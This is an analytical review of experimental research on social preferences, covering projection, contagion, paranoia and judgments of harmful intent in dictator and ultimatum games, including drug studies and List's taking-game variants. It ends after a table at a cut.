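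Other experiments suggest a figure lower than a third. About 11% of choosers looked competitive in Charness and Grosskopf's games, and 12% in Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk's study would pay to hurt a richer recipient. Andreoni and Miller's figure is the closest, at 23%, but it also includes people who would reduce everyone's payoffs when they themselves were far behind.

The data from the second experiment could answer the question without any formula. In about 16% of the 625 possible games, the chooser gets the same payoff from both options and only the recipient's payoff differs. If each participant made about 60 choices, roughly 10 were in such games, for a total of about 700 across all participants. If someone earns more than the recipient under both options but still repeatedly picks the lower payoff for the recipient, including with partners they have never met before, that is much stronger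 evidence of spite than a fitted weight slightly below zero.

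## Do people assume that others want what they want?

The observers in Stanley and colleagues' second experiment disagreed considerably about how altruistic strangers would be. Perhaps each observer used their own preferences as a first guess about the strangers' preferences, which psychologists call projection. The opposite effect, contagion, occurs when a person's own preferences shift towards those they have observed.

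### When projection makes sense

Projection can be reasonable, because someone who knows little about a group they belong to still knows one member well, themselves, and ignoring that member would waste evidence. Barnby, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) remark in *Self-other generalisation shapes social interaction and is disrupted in borderline personality disorder* that projection may nevertheless seem to go against rational belief formation.

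Suppose an observer wants to guess a stranger's altruism weight. If weights follow a bell curve around an unknown average, the best guess is

$$\frac{k\,m + w + n\,\bar{y}}{k + 1 + n}$$

where m is what the observer would have guessed before considering their own preferences, w is their own weight, and ȳ is the average weight of n other people they have observed. The number k expresses how much the initial guess is worth, counted in people.

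Suppose k is 1 and an observer with a weight of 0.6 would otherwise have guessed 0.2. If they have observed nobody, their best guess is 0.4, halfway between the two. If they have observed eight people with an average weight of 0.1, their best guess falls to 0.16, and their own preferences make up only a tenth of the evidence. Rational projection should therefore fade quickly as people learn about others. It should also be weaker in anyone with good reason to think they are unusual.

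In 1977 Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House described the "false consensus effect", in which people who make a particular choice give higher estimates of how common it is than people who choose differently. This difference is not necessarily a mistake, because a person's own choice is some evidence of what others would choose. It is a mistake if people give their own choice more weight than any other person's. Engelmann and Strobel reported in 2000 that the false consensus effect disappears when people get representative information about others and earn money for accurate estimates.

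### What choosers expect of other choosers

Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2013), in *Elicited beliefs and social information in modified dictator games*, paid people for accurate guesses but at first gave them no information about others. Their 120 choosers in Barcelona played 16 three-option games for real money. In one game, a chooser could take 17 units and leave the recipient 8, give up 1 unit to raise the recipient to 12, or give up 1 unit to cut the recipient to 4. Each chooser then guessed how many of 10 choosers in the same session had picked each option.

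The researchers sorted 116 of the choosers into four types by the choices they made. About 47% were selfish, 21% were equality-seekers, 19% had social-welfare preferences and 13% were competitors. The table compares what each type did with what they expected of others.

| Type | Kept the most: did | Expected | Paid to help: did | Expected | Paid to harm: did | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
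| Selfish | 97% | 89% | 2% | 7% | 1% | 5% |
| Social-welfare | 37% | 55% | 57% | 31% | 5% | 14% |
| Equality-seeker | 59% | 64% | 32% | 22% | 8% | 14% |
| Competitor | 52% | 61% | 8% | 13% | 40% | 26% |
| Everyone | 72% | 74% | 19% | 15% | 8% | 11% |

The overall averages are quite accurate, but the types differ greatly. Competitors, for example, expected more than three times as much harm as actually occurred.

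Iriberri and Rey-Biel conclude that selfish people are the most prone to false consensus, because they can hardly imagine anyone paying to change another person's payoff. The averages only partly support this conclusion. Selfish choosers overestimated the share of selfish choices by 17 percentage points, but choosers with social-welfare preferences underestimated it by the same amount.

It is harder to say whether the students projected too much. For the selfish option, each type's expectation lies roughly half to two thirds of the way from the true figure to that type's own behaviour. If their initial guesses would otherwise have been about right, this corresponds to a k between 0.5 and 1. They would then have given everything they knew about other people no more weight than one classmate's choices. That seems too little, although few of them probably had much experience with games like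 these.

Beliefs about others might also influence choices, since someone who thinks that everyone else keeps the money may feel free to keep it too. In the last part of the experiment, choosers played the same games again, and half of them first learned what 10 others had done. The share of selfish choices rose from 72% overall in the first part to 75% among those who had this information and 77% among those who did not. About half of the choosers who had not been selfish at first changed type, while almost none of the selfish ones did. Iriberri and Rey-Biel attribute the changes mainly to repetition. These results give little support to the idea that beliefs about others drive choices, but they do not rule it out.

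Aksoy and Weesie (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian analysis of outcome- and process-based social preferences and beliefs*, found a strong link between people's own preferences and their beliefs about others' preferences in binary dictator games. The link was about as strong in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, even though people in that game put a negative weight, on average, on the other player's payoff. Their results "refute rational beliefs", but this standard of rationality is demanding because it requires people's beliefs to match the true distribution of preferences, which even someone who reasons perfectly well may not know.

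### The Intentions Game

Barnby and colleagues tested for projection and contagion together in what they call the Intentions Game, which has three phases:

1. The participant makes 36 choices between two ways to split points with an anonymous partner.
2. The participant predicts 54 choices by a new partner and learns after each one whether the prediction was right.
3. The participant makes the same 36 choices as in the first phase, with a third partner.

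Projection should appear in participants' early predictions in the second phase. Contagion should appear as a shift in their own preferences towards the second partner's between the first and third phases. The partners were computer programs. An algorithm estimated each participant's preferences from the first phase and built a second partner that would disagree with them about half the time.

The models use a simplified version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula,

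$$U(x, y) = s\,x + c\,\max(x - y,\, 0)$$

where s is the weight on one's own payoff and c is the weight on being ahead. Barnby and colleagues write these as α and β, but here those letters already stand for envy and guilt. A negative c means that the person dislikes being ahead, like a positive guilt parameter, and a positive c means that they enjoy it. The formula has no term for being behind.

In the paper's examples, someone with a positive s prefers (10, 10) to (10, 5) if c is negative. They prefer (8, 1) to (10, 5) only if c is greater than s, because they must give up 2 points to increase their lead by 2. They prefer (5, 5) to (10, 5) only if c is below −s. Barnby and colleagues call that last choice prosocial, but the chooser loses 5 points and the recipient gains nothing. An altruist would have no reason to make it, so c measures a dislike of being ahead rather than general kindness.

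Four models combine the two processes in every possible way.

| Model | Starting belief about the partner | Own preferences after observing the partner | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection and contagion | Centred on own preferences | Shift towards the partner's | 6 |
| Projection only | Centred on own preferences | Stay the same | 6 |
| Contagion only | Estimated separately | Shift towards the partner's | 8 |
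| Neither | Estimated separately | Stay the same | 8 |

The models without projection have two more parameters, for what the participant initially expects the partner's s and c to be. In all four models, the participant has a range of uncertainty around each preference, both their own and the partner's.

Contagion is stronger when people are unsure what they want themselves and sure what their partner wants. In the simplest version, each preference is weighted in inverse proportion to the square of its uncertainty. A person who is twice as uncertain about their own preference as about their partner's would move four fifths of the way towards the partner's preference, or one fifth of the way if the uncertainties were reversed.

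### How the two groups differed

The participants were 50 people with borderline personality disorder and a comparison group of 53 people without any mental health diagnosis. The disorder involves unstable relationships and difficulty regulating emotions. The groups were similar in age, gender, education and the deprivation of the areas where they lived.

The model with both projection and contagion best described the comparison group. Barnby and colleagues estimated that it applied to 59% of the group, with a 98% probability that it was the most common model. The model with neither process best described people with the disorder. It applied to an estimated 54% of them, with an 86% probability that it was the most common. Other models better described a large minority of each group.

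People with the disorder disliked being ahead about as much as the comparison group did (their average c was −6.6, versus −7.5), but they put less weight on their own payoff (10.6 versus 18.4). When choosing between an equal split and a larger payoff for themselves, they chose the equal split an average of 5.2 times out of 12, compared with 2.9 for the comparison group.

Yet they did not expect others to share this dislike of being ahead. Their starting belief about the partner's c averaged −0.5, close to complete neutrality. They did project the weight they put on their own payoff, expecting the partner to put a similar weight on their own. Barnby and colleagues acknowledge that a projection model with a very wide range of uncertainty gives a similar picture, so these participants may have started from their own preferences but placed little trust in them as a guide.

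People with the disorder also changed their beliefs about the partner less during the second phase and ended up more certain of those beliefs. Even when the researchers assumed that everyone was open to contagion, the comparison group's own preferences shifted more than those of people with the disorder. In an exploratory analysis across both groups, people who reported more childhood trauma shifted less in how much they valued their own payoff, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

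None of this clearly affected how accurately people predicted their partner's choices. The comparison group was right 77% of the time and people with the disorder 73%. The difference was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with an advantage of up to about 10 percentage points for the comparison group. Projection could not help in this design, because a participant's own choice matched the partner's only 49% of the time. People who projected should have predicted better at first if the partner had been more like them.

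### How strong is the evidence from the game?

The model comparison shows that people's own preferences approximate their starting beliefs well, but it does not prove that they project those preferences onto others. Most people in the comparison group might have mildly disliked being ahead and also expected most strangers to feel the same, perhaps from experience. A model that set each person's expectations equal to their own preferences would then fit fairly well, with fewer parameters than a model that estimated them separately. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show that people with unusual preferences also have unusual expectations. A model that gave everyone the same starting belief would have been a useful comparison.

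The evidence for contagion has a different weakness, which is that no group chose twice without observing a partner in between. In Iriberri and Rey-Biel's study, people became more selfish when they chose again, even when they did not learn what others had done. Something similar may have happened here. Between the first phase and the third, the comparison group's choices of equality over a larger payoff fell from 2.9 to 2.0 out of 12. Among people with the disorder they fell from 5.2 to 3.8, although the model that best described this group allows no change.

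On average, the second partners cared less about equality than the participants did, so a general drift away from equality would look partly like a shift towards the partner. Such a drift cannot explain the whole shift, because the partners also put less weight on their own payoffs than the participants did, and participants who became more selfish would have moved away from them in that respect.

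### Why did Stanley and colleagues find no projection?

Stanley and colleagues ran a test that the Intentions Game lacked. Their 73 participants both made choices and predicted other people's, so the researchers could check whether people with a high altruism weight also expected high altruism from others. They found almost no relationship. The correlation between people's own parameters and those they expected in others was 0.03 for altruism, 0.06 for the weight on one's own payoff, 0.08 for envy and −0.07 for guilt. The highest of the eight correlations was 0.20, for the exponent on one's own payoff, and none was statistically significant. Stanley and colleagues conclude that their results do not support projection.

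With 73 people, a correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value from about −0.20 to 0.26. After the correction for testing eight parameters, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.40 or larger, so it could easily have missed a moderate amount of projection.

Noise in the estimates makes any real link look even weaker. In the researchers' simulations, estimated guilt parameters correlated with the true ones at 0.60. If their estimates of observers' beliefs are equally noisy, a true correlation of 0.5 between a person's own guilt parameter and the one they expect in others would appear as 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.18. Altruism is easier to estimate (0.86 in the simulations), so the same true correlation would appear as 0.37. The data make an observed correlation that high unlikely, which is evidence against strong projection of altruism. But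 the method is probably less accurate for real people than for simulated ones, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The overlap between altruism, envy and guilt in the formula adds to the problem. Someone who always predicted that others would choose exactly as they would themselves might get a high altruism weight as a chooser and a high guilt parameter as an observer. Comparing the parameters one at a time would then fail to detect the projection, even though it was perfect.

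The tasks also differed in how much people knew about others' choices. Iriberri and Rey-Biel's choosers had seen nobody else's choices when they guessed. Stanley and colleagues' participants predicted the choices of several partners and saw the actual choice after each prediction. Their own preferences should soon have had little influence on their predictions, according to the formula for the best guess. The model is meant to estimate what they believed before they saw a partner's choices, but only the first few predictions about each partner are direct evidence of those beliefs.

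Aksoy and Weesie found a strong link in binary dictator games too, so the two-option format cannot explain the null result. A combination of low power, noisy parameters and the information participants received seems a better explanation than an absence of projection. Stanley and colleagues' data could be used to test for projection more directly, without any parameters, by checking whether a participant's own choices predict their first guess about each new partner better than another participant's choices do.

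### Can people learn to dislike being ahead?

It is more surprising that people adopt someone else's preference when acting on it costs them money. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* reports two experiments, each with 200 people in the United States, on whether people can learn from someone else to dislike being ahead. The experiments used the ultimatum game, in which a person who rejects 90 cents because the proposer would get only 10 gives up a lot to avoid being ahead. The proposer loses money too, so an altruist would never do this.

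Participants first responded to offers that gave them between about 10 and 90 cents out of a dollar. Next, they accepted or rejected offers on behalf of another person, the "teacher", and learned after each decision what the teacher would have preferred. One group's teacher objected only to getting less than the proposer, while the other group's teacher also objected to getting more. Finally, all participants responded to offers for themselves again.

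In the first experiment, the second group's rejection rate rose by 10 percentage points more than the first group's for offers of 70 cents, and by 15 points more for offers of 90 cents. The second group's fairness ratings of these offers also fell by about one point more on a seven-point scale.

The researchers then compared two accounts of how participants had learned what the teacher wanted. In simple reinforcement learning, the participant learns a separate value for accepting and rejecting each offer. In the preference model, the participant uses the feedback to estimate the teacher's envy and guilt parameters. The preference model fitted best of the seven models tested, including a version of reinforcement learning in which learning about one offer carried over to similar offers.

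The second experiment tested the difference more directly by withholding feedback on the most extreme offers. Simple reinforcement learning gives a participant no reason to change their response to an offer on which they have had no feedback. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, by contrast, a teacher with guilt parameter β values 70 cents against the proposer's 30 at

$$70 - 40\beta$$

and rejecting it at 0. If the teacher rejects it, β must be above 1.75. The same teacher values 90 cents against 10 at 90 − 80β, which is negative whenever β is above 1.125. Anyone who has worked out that the teacher would reject 70 cents can therefore infer that the teacher would reject 90 as well.

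Participants whose teacher disliked being ahead inferred this during the learning phase, and increasingly rejected 90 cents on the teacher's behalf. When they later decided for themselves, their rejection rate for that offer had risen by 12 percentage points more than the other group's. Such a teacher is an extreme case. Fehr and Schmidt use β to measure how much a person dislikes being ahead, and they thought even a β of 1 implausible.

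The journal's editors called the evidence for the main claims incomplete. The study compared two teachers, one of whom accepted every offer that put them ahead, so part of the difference might come from participants who learned from that teacher to feel less guilty. This is less likely because, in the first experiment, only the group whose teacher disliked being ahead clearly changed how often they rejected such offers. The researchers agree that a stricter test would include an indifferent teacher or no feedback. Participants also made their final decisions right after a long series of corrections, so some may have followed the teacher's rule without adopting the teacher's preference.

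### When fair offers teach too little

A person's own preferences can distort their beliefs about others even if they never assume that others want the same things. Rojek-Giffin, Lebreton and colleagues (2023), in *Learning rules of engagement for social exchange within and between groups*, showed how this can happen in bargaining. They had 420 people make repeated ultimatum offers out of 20 units to strangers from three groups, each marked by a symbol. The groups differed in the smallest offer they would accept, and proposers had to learn this by trial and error.

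Suppose a proposer who dislikes inequality offers everyone 9 or 10 units, and nearly everyone accepts. The proposer never learns that the most lenient group would have accepted much less, because only a low offer could reveal that. In the researchers' simulations, such proposers overestimated how much the lenient group demanded, even though they updated their beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule.

To test this, the researchers also had each participant bargain with computer programs that behaved exactly like the human groups. Participants knew this, and they had no reason to be fair to a program. Their first offers were about 0.7 units higher to humans than to programs. At the end, 364 participants estimated how likely each group was to accept each possible offer. They thought the lenient group was less likely to accept offers when its members were human, although the two versions behaved identically.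 The evidence for this difference was moderate (p = 0.023), and the other two groups showed no reliable difference, as the simulations had predicted.

In daily life, how people treat others partly determines the evidence they see about others' motives. A fair-minded person may come to believe that others insist on fairness because they have never offered anyone less than a fair share. In a survey of preferences and beliefs, this mistake would look just like projection. Someone watching a dictator game cannot make it, because the experimenter decides which choices they see.

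## When is selfishness read as malice?

A chooser who keeps all the money may want more for themselves or may want the recipient to have less, though the first explanation usually seems more likely. Suppose a chooser can keep 50 cents or split it evenly. With money counted in units of 25 cents and a temperature of 1, the softmax rule gives a purely selfish person a 73% chance of keeping everything and a spiteful person with an altruism weight of −1 an 88% chance. An observer who thinks that 10% of choosers are spiteful and the rest are selfish should, after seeing someone keep the money, put the chance that this person is spiteful at only 12%, so the observer's conclusion depends mostly on what they believed beforehand.

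Psychologists have used this ambiguity to study paranoia, the unfounded belief that others intend harm. Most participants were members of the public who filled in a questionnaire about paranoid thoughts, so "more paranoid" here means a higher score, not a diagnosis.

### Rating the two motives separately

For *Paranoia and the social representation of others*, Raihani and Bell (2017) gave the questionnaire to 3,229 people online. At least five days later, 1,274 of them played the recipient in a binary dictator game and 1,123 watched a game between two other people. The chooser could split 50 cents evenly or leave the recipient with nothing. In some games the chooser started with the money and could give half of it away. In others the recipient started with it and the chooser could take half or all of it.

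Participants then used two sliders, each running from 1 to 100, to rate how much the chooser had wanted to earn more and how much the chooser had wanted to reduce the recipient's bonus. Because the sliders were separate, participants could indicate that both motives had mattered, or that neither had.

The average rating was 72.5 for self-interest and 20.5 for harmful intent, so most people did not read selfishness as malice. The table shows what raised each rating, with effects on a log-odds scale where 0 means no effect.

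| Comparison | Harmful intent | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| More paranoid participant (by two standard deviations) | 0.83 | −0.13 (not reliable) |
| Chooser kept everything instead of splitting | 0.56 | 3.74 |
| Chooser took money instead of giving it | 0.77 | 0.77 |

An effect of 0.83 means that the more paranoid participant had about 2.3 times the odds of giving a harm rating above any given level. Paranoia raised harm ratings about as much for choosers who split the money as for those who kept it all. It had no reliable overall effect on self-interest ratings, so more paranoid people did not think worse of choosers in every way.

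Taking money raised harm ratings at least as much as leaving the recipient with nothing did. The question may partly explain this, because some participants may have rated the act instead of the motive. Someone who takes 25 cents from the recipient reduces the recipient's bonus even if they only want the money.

Raihani and Bell had expected paranoia to matter more for recipients, who had their own money at stake, than for uninvolved observers. They found no such difference and concluded that paranoia involves a negative view of people in general, not only a sense of personal threat. The large sample makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The estimated difference between the two roles was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.58, and at the top of that range paranoia would matter considerably more for recipients.

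### Six rounds with the same chooser

In *Paranoia, sensitization and social inference* (2020), Barnby, Deeley and colleagues had people in the UK play six rounds with each of three choosers, because an observer learns little from one choice. In each round, the chooser took half or all of the participant's 10 pence. The fair chooser always took half, the unfair one always took all, and the partly fair one did each about half the time. Participants rated both motives after every round. The researchers ran the experiment twice and analysed data from 812 people the first time and 885 the second.

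| | Harm, first study | Harm, second study | Self-interest, first study | Self-interest, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less fair chooser | 2.22 | 2.00 | 4.33 | 4.59 |
| Meeting a less fair chooser first | −1.12 | −1.17 | −0.82 | −0.71 |
| More paranoid participant (by one standard deviation) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.01 | −0.03 |

The effect of paranoia closely matches Raihani and Bell's earlier result, which was 0.83 for a difference of two standard deviations, or about 0.42 for one. Paranoia again had no detectable effect on self-interest ratings.

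The chooser's behaviour affected ratings of harmful intent much more than the participant's paranoia did. In the first study, participants gave unfair choosers an average harm rating of about 54 and fair ones about 24. In the second, the averages were 47 and 21. Ratings rose over the six rounds with an unfair chooser and fell with a fair one.

The order in which people met the choosers also made a large difference to how they judged the same behaviour. The researchers combined the two studies and estimated that meeting a less fair chooser first lowered harm ratings by 16.7 points for unfair choosers and 3.6 points for fair ones. Perhaps someone who takes everything looks worse to people who have just met someone who didn't.

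Barnby and colleagues also report that more paranoid people reached a high harm rating earlier, which they interpret as greater sensitivity to threat. But someone whose first rating is 55 will pass 60 sooner than someone who starts at 15, even if both learn at the same speed. A similar problem affects their finding that more paranoid people lowered their harm ratings more while playing with a fair chooser. Those people started with higher ratings, so they had more room to lower them. The effect was also only just statistically significant.

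The researchers had predicted that anxiety and worry would raise harm ratings too, but neither did.

### A joint belief about two motives

Barnby, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent*, built a model of how participants might have reached these ratings. It divides harmful intent and self-interest into nine levels each, which gives 81 possible combinations. The model then works as follows:

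1. Before the first round, the observer has a best guess about each motive and a degree of uncertainty around it. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives a prior for all 81 combinations.
2. The observer has a rule for how choosers with each combination of motives behave. The stronger either motive is, the more likely the chooser is to take everything.
3. After each round, the observer updates all 81 probabilities by Bayes' rule.
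4. The ratings are random draws from the resulting beliefs.
5. When a new chooser arrives, the observer mixes the prior for the last chooser with the final belief about that chooser. A learning rate sets how much of the final belief carries over.

A smaller version of the model, with two levels of each motive, shows why the model tracks the two motives together. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the chooser wants to do harm and a 70% chance that the chooser wants more money.

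| Chooser's motives | Belief before | Chance of taking everything | Belief after the chooser takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Self-interest only | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Harm only | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Both | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Belief in self-interest rises from 70% to 89%, while belief in harmful intent rises only from 20% to 28%. The two beliefs were independent at first but are now linked. Belief in harmful intent would rise to 67% if the observer learned that the chooser didn't care about money, because nothing else could easily explain the choice. It would fall to 23% if the observer learned that the chooser did.

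The model also includes "policy uncertainty" (u), which is how loosely the observer thinks behaviour follows from motives. The modellers raise the probabilities in the second step to the power of 1/u and rescale them to sum to 1. In the small example, seeing a fair split lowers the observer's belief in harm from 20% to about 5% if u is 1, but only to 11% if u is 2. Someone who thinks behaviour is a poor guide to motives therefore finds a fair split less reassuring.

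Barnby and colleagues fitted the model to the ratings from both studies of the repeated game. More paranoid participants had higher policy uncertainty (an effect of 0.09) and were slightly less sure of their initial beliefs about harmful intent (0.04) and self-interest (0.03). Paranoia was not associated with the learning rate itself. The "reduction in social learning" in the paper's title refers to a more indirect result, that among more paranoid people, a low learning rate was more closely linked to a strong initial belief in harm.

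The model gave participants' actual pairs of ratings a typical probability of about 7%, compared with about 1% for guessing. Simulated ratings from the fitted model also reproduced the effects of paranoia and order, but this is a weak test because the simulations used values fitted to each person's own ratings. The order effect is hard to reconcile with the model, since carrying beliefs over from an unfair chooser should make people more suspicious of the next one.

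Policy uncertainty is also hard to interpret. Barnby and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether participants thought choosers were erratic or were erratic in their own ratings. This matters because careless participants could look paranoid. Paranoia scores run from 32 to 160 and averaged about 51, so random answers would give a score well above average. The sliders started at 50, so someone who barely moved them would also give a fair chooser an above-average harm rating.

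Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain why more paranoid people give higher harm ratings. In *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia*, Barnby, Mehta and Moutoussis (2022) tested 693 people and again found this pattern. The effect fell only from 0.12 to 0.10 after they adjusted for age, sex, reasoning ability and understanding of the task, though none of these directly measures attention.

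In that study, each participant played 20 rounds with one chooser, who switched from mostly fair to mostly unfair choices, or the reverse, after the tenth. More paranoid people changed their harm ratings less after the switch. They again had higher policy uncertainty and began with a stronger belief in harmful intent. The smaller change in their ratings counts against the suggestion from earlier experiments that paranoid people's beliefs about harm are unusually changeable. When a chooser's behaviour changed, paranoid people were more inclined to revise their view of the chooser's self-interest than of the chooser's wish to do harm.

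### What drugs do to the two ratings

Antipsychotic drugs, which can reduce paranoid delusions, mainly block receptors for the brain chemical dopamine. If dopamine affects how people judge intentions, these drugs should lower harm ratings even in healthy people. *Dopamine manipulations modulate paranoid social inferences in healthy people* (Barnby, Bell and colleagues, 2020) tested this in 27 healthy men. Each man played the six-round game on three days at least a week apart, with a different treatment each day: 3 mg of haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors; 150 mg of L-DOPA, which increases the supply of dopamine; or a placebo. Neither the men nor the researchers knew which treatment was given on which day.

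| Compared with placebo | Harmful intent | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| Haloperidol | −0.61 | +0.43 |
| L-DOPA | −0.16 (not reliable) | −0.10 (not reliable) |

Haloperidol lowered harm ratings, as the researchers had predicted, but it also raised self-interest ratings, which they had not predicted. Sleepiness or indifference alone would probably not have moved the men's two ratings in opposite directions.

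The researchers had also predicted that L-DOPA would raise harm ratings, but it did not. They report that the drug lowered harm ratings for fair choosers, with an effect of −1.033 and a 95% confidence interval from −1.034 to −1.033. An interval that narrow is not believable with 27 people and probably reflects a calculation problem. The overall results in the table have more plausible intervals, but even those may be too narrow because the analysis assumed that each drug affected everyone equally.

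Barnby, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *D2/D3 dopamine supports the precision of mental state inferences*, is a new analysis of the same experiment, not a replication. It includes 28 men, apparently because it kept one whom the first analysis had left out for a very high paranoia score. In the new model, the chance that a chooser takes everything is

$$P(\text{takes everything}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[w_0 + w_H(H - 5) + w_S(S - 5)]}}$$

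where H is harmful intent and S is self-interest, each on a scale from 1 to 9. The weights w_H and w_S set how strongly each motive affects behaviour in the observer's mind, and w₀ sets the general tendency to take everything. If w_H is large, each choice gives the observer a lot of information about harmful intent.

Haloperidol raised w_H, so the men's beliefs about harm depended more on what the chooser did. It also made them carry over more of what they had learned from one chooser to the next. It had no significant effect on their initial belief in harmful intent or on policy uncertainty. Ratings of self-interest and harmful intent were almost uncorrelated under placebo (0.03) but negatively correlated under haloperidol (−0.22), so men on the drug who rated a chooser as more self-interested tended to rate the chooser as less harmful. Barnby and colleagues suggest that the drug makes other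 people's actions seem less relevant to oneself, though they did not measure this.

Neither analysis can show that haloperidol treats paranoia by changing these judgments, because none of the men was a patient. The experiment included no women and tested only one dose of each drug. It had no comparison task without other people, such as a slot machine game, so haloperidol may have changed how the men learned in general. The L-DOPA results don't support the idea that more dopamine simply means more suspicion. Lower harm ratings are not necessarily more accurate, because nobody knew the choosers' real motives.

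In *Impressions about harm are formed rapidly and then refined, modulated by serotonin*, Moutoussis, Barnby and colleagues (2024) used a similar game to test citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on the brain chemical serotonin. They gave healthy people either the drug or a placebo for a week. Citalopram helped participants refine their judgments as they learned about a chooser. The researchers had also expected it to make first impressions kinder, but it did not.

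The study also suggests that people start by sorting others into something like types, then move towards a scale as they see more choices. In the model that fitted best, observers first classify a chooser as good or bad for them on each motive, then gradually learn what "good" or "bad" means for that person. This model had a median BIC of 372, compared with 447 for a model with six fixed levels of each motive, and it fitted clearly better for 64 of the 73 participants.

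### From suspicion to punishment

A person who sees malice in a selfish choice may want to retaliate. Raihani and Bell (2017), in *Conflict and cooperation in paranoia*, invited back 2,132 of their earlier participants for another dictator game. The chooser had 55 cents and could give away any amount in steps of 5 cents. The recipient started with 5 cents and could spend it to take 15 cents from the chooser. Choosers didn't know recipients could do this until after they had decided, so fear of punishment could not have made them more generous.

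Recipients said in advance which gifts they would punish, and 44.4% would punish at least one. More paranoid recipients were more likely to do so, and they punished more generous gifts. An increase of two standard deviations in paranoia was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of punishing (log-odds coefficient 0.48). Participants who had given higher harm ratings in the earlier study were also more likely to punish, and these ratings accounted for part of the link between paranoia and punishment. A reviewer suggested this analysis, which the researchers had not planned.

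Punishment, like the choice that provokes it, can have more than one motive. A recipient who pays 5 cents to take 15 from a chooser who is ahead narrows the gap by 10 cents, so they might do it only because they dislike being behind. They might also do it out of anger. Quillien and colleagues found that people were angrier with choosers who seemed to value them less, even without any sign of malice.

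More paranoid participants also gave less when they were choosers. They also made lower offers in an ultimatum game, even though people who fear a hostile response should offer more. Raihani and Bell conclude that self-interest explains this lack of generosity better than distrust does. The link between paranoia and lower generosity may not be reliable, because a later study, *Social identification and paranoia*, found no association between paranoia and either cooperation or trust.

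Another possibility is that some of these people assume others are like them. Raihani, Martinez-Gatell and colleagues (2020), in *Social Reward, Punishment, and Prosociality in Paranoia*, found that more paranoid people reported enjoying negative social interactions more and helpful ones less, and gave higher ratings of harmful intent. A person who sometimes enjoys hurting others has some reason to think that a stranger might too. Such projection could explain the results, but they could also arise if people who expect hostility learn to enjoy fighting back.

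### Why bad impressions are easier to change

If people tend to misread selfishness as malice, it matters how easily they change their minds. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) studied this with a different task in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*. Participants predicted the choices of two people who could give a stranger more electric shocks for more money. The "bad" one would give an extra shock for 43 pence, while the "good" one required £2.40. After every third prediction, they rated each person from nasty to nice, and in most of the studies they also rated how certain they were.

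The researchers arranged the choices so that an ideal observer would learn equally well about both people, but participants didn't. In the first study, 38 participants rated their uncertainty at 28.6 for the bad person and 20.6 for the good one, and the model showed that their beliefs about the bad person changed more readily. The pattern recurred in larger samples. In one of these, participants trusted the good person with about twice as much money as the bad one, so their impressions affected their behavior.

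Siegel and colleagues propose that a person who seems threatening makes observers more alert and less certain, and so readier to learn. When 30 other people predicted what most people would do, their average prediction did not differ reliably from the midpoint between the good and bad choosers. This counts against the alternative explanation that bad choices are more surprising because people expect others to be good. The effect also did not appear when participants learned about skilled and unskilled basketball players, although beliefs about a morally bad person's basketball skill were less stable too.

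In the last study, 364 participants each learned about one person whose behaviour then improved or worsened. Participants revised their ratings by an average of 19.0 points if the person had started out bad and 14.9 if they had started out good. This difference was larger when behaviour improved, which could make it easier to forgive someone after a mistaken first impression. Still, ratings changed about twice as much when behaviour worsened (22.1 points) as when it improved (11.5).

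Siegel and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to serious wrongdoing. The bad person in their task also wasn't strictly malicious, because they gave shocks to earn money rather than to cause harm. An observer who thinks someone wants to cause harm may be less willing to reconsider that judgment. The 2022 study of choosers who switched behaviour fits this possibility, since more paranoid people revised their harm ratings less.

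### Is a high malice rating a mistake?

Some choosers may be spiteful, even if Stanley and colleagues' estimate of a third is probably too high, so an observer who suspects malice may sometimes be right. Raihani and Bell note that they did not ask participants about past trauma, so they could not tell whether suspicion was unfounded or a reaction to real harm. Someone who has often been mistreated has reason to start out expecting more people to be spiteful.

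Mistakes are harder to identify because participants were asked to rate on sliders how much a motive mattered, not how likely it was. A harm rating of 20 could mean that the participant was 20% sure of malice, or quite sure that malice had played a small part. Without knowing which the participant meant, we can't use an ideal observer to determine the correct rating.

Changes in ratings are more informative. In the example at the start of this section, the observer thinks 10% of choosers are spiteful. After a particular chooser keeps everything six times, the observer should put the chance that this chooser is spiteful at about 25%. After six even splits, it should be below 0.1%. Even an observer who starts at 50% should be below 1% after six even splits. A very high harm rating at that point is hard to defend, unless the observer believes that the chooser is hiding their motives or that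 behaviour is weak evidence of motives.

A better test would be a choice such as (4, 1) over (4, 4), where the chooser gains nothing by leaving the recipient with less. None of the dictator games in these paranoia studies offered that option. The studies can show that more paranoid people see more malice in the same behaviour, but not whether those people are better or worse than others at recognising a spiteful chooser.

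## How far do motives inferred in the game hold outside it?

Almost every formula so far describes choosers by how they value payoffs. Those values often change when the person gets different options, reads different instructions or leaves the laboratory, although they should stay the same if they belong to the person. An observer who sees someone give away 2 dollars may therefore correctly predict further gifts in the same game and still be wrong about what that person would do elsewhere.

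### When choosers can also take

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) had students at the University of Maryland each play one of four versions of the game. In every version, the recipient started with 5 dollars and the chooser with 10. Choosers in the ordinary version could give away up to 5 dollars. In the second version, they could also take 1 dollar from the recipient, and in the third, they could take up to 5 dollars. The fourth also let them take up to 5 dollars, but both people had earned their money by handling a charity's mail for half an hour.

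| Version | Choosers | Share who gave | Average change for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | +$1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | +$0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

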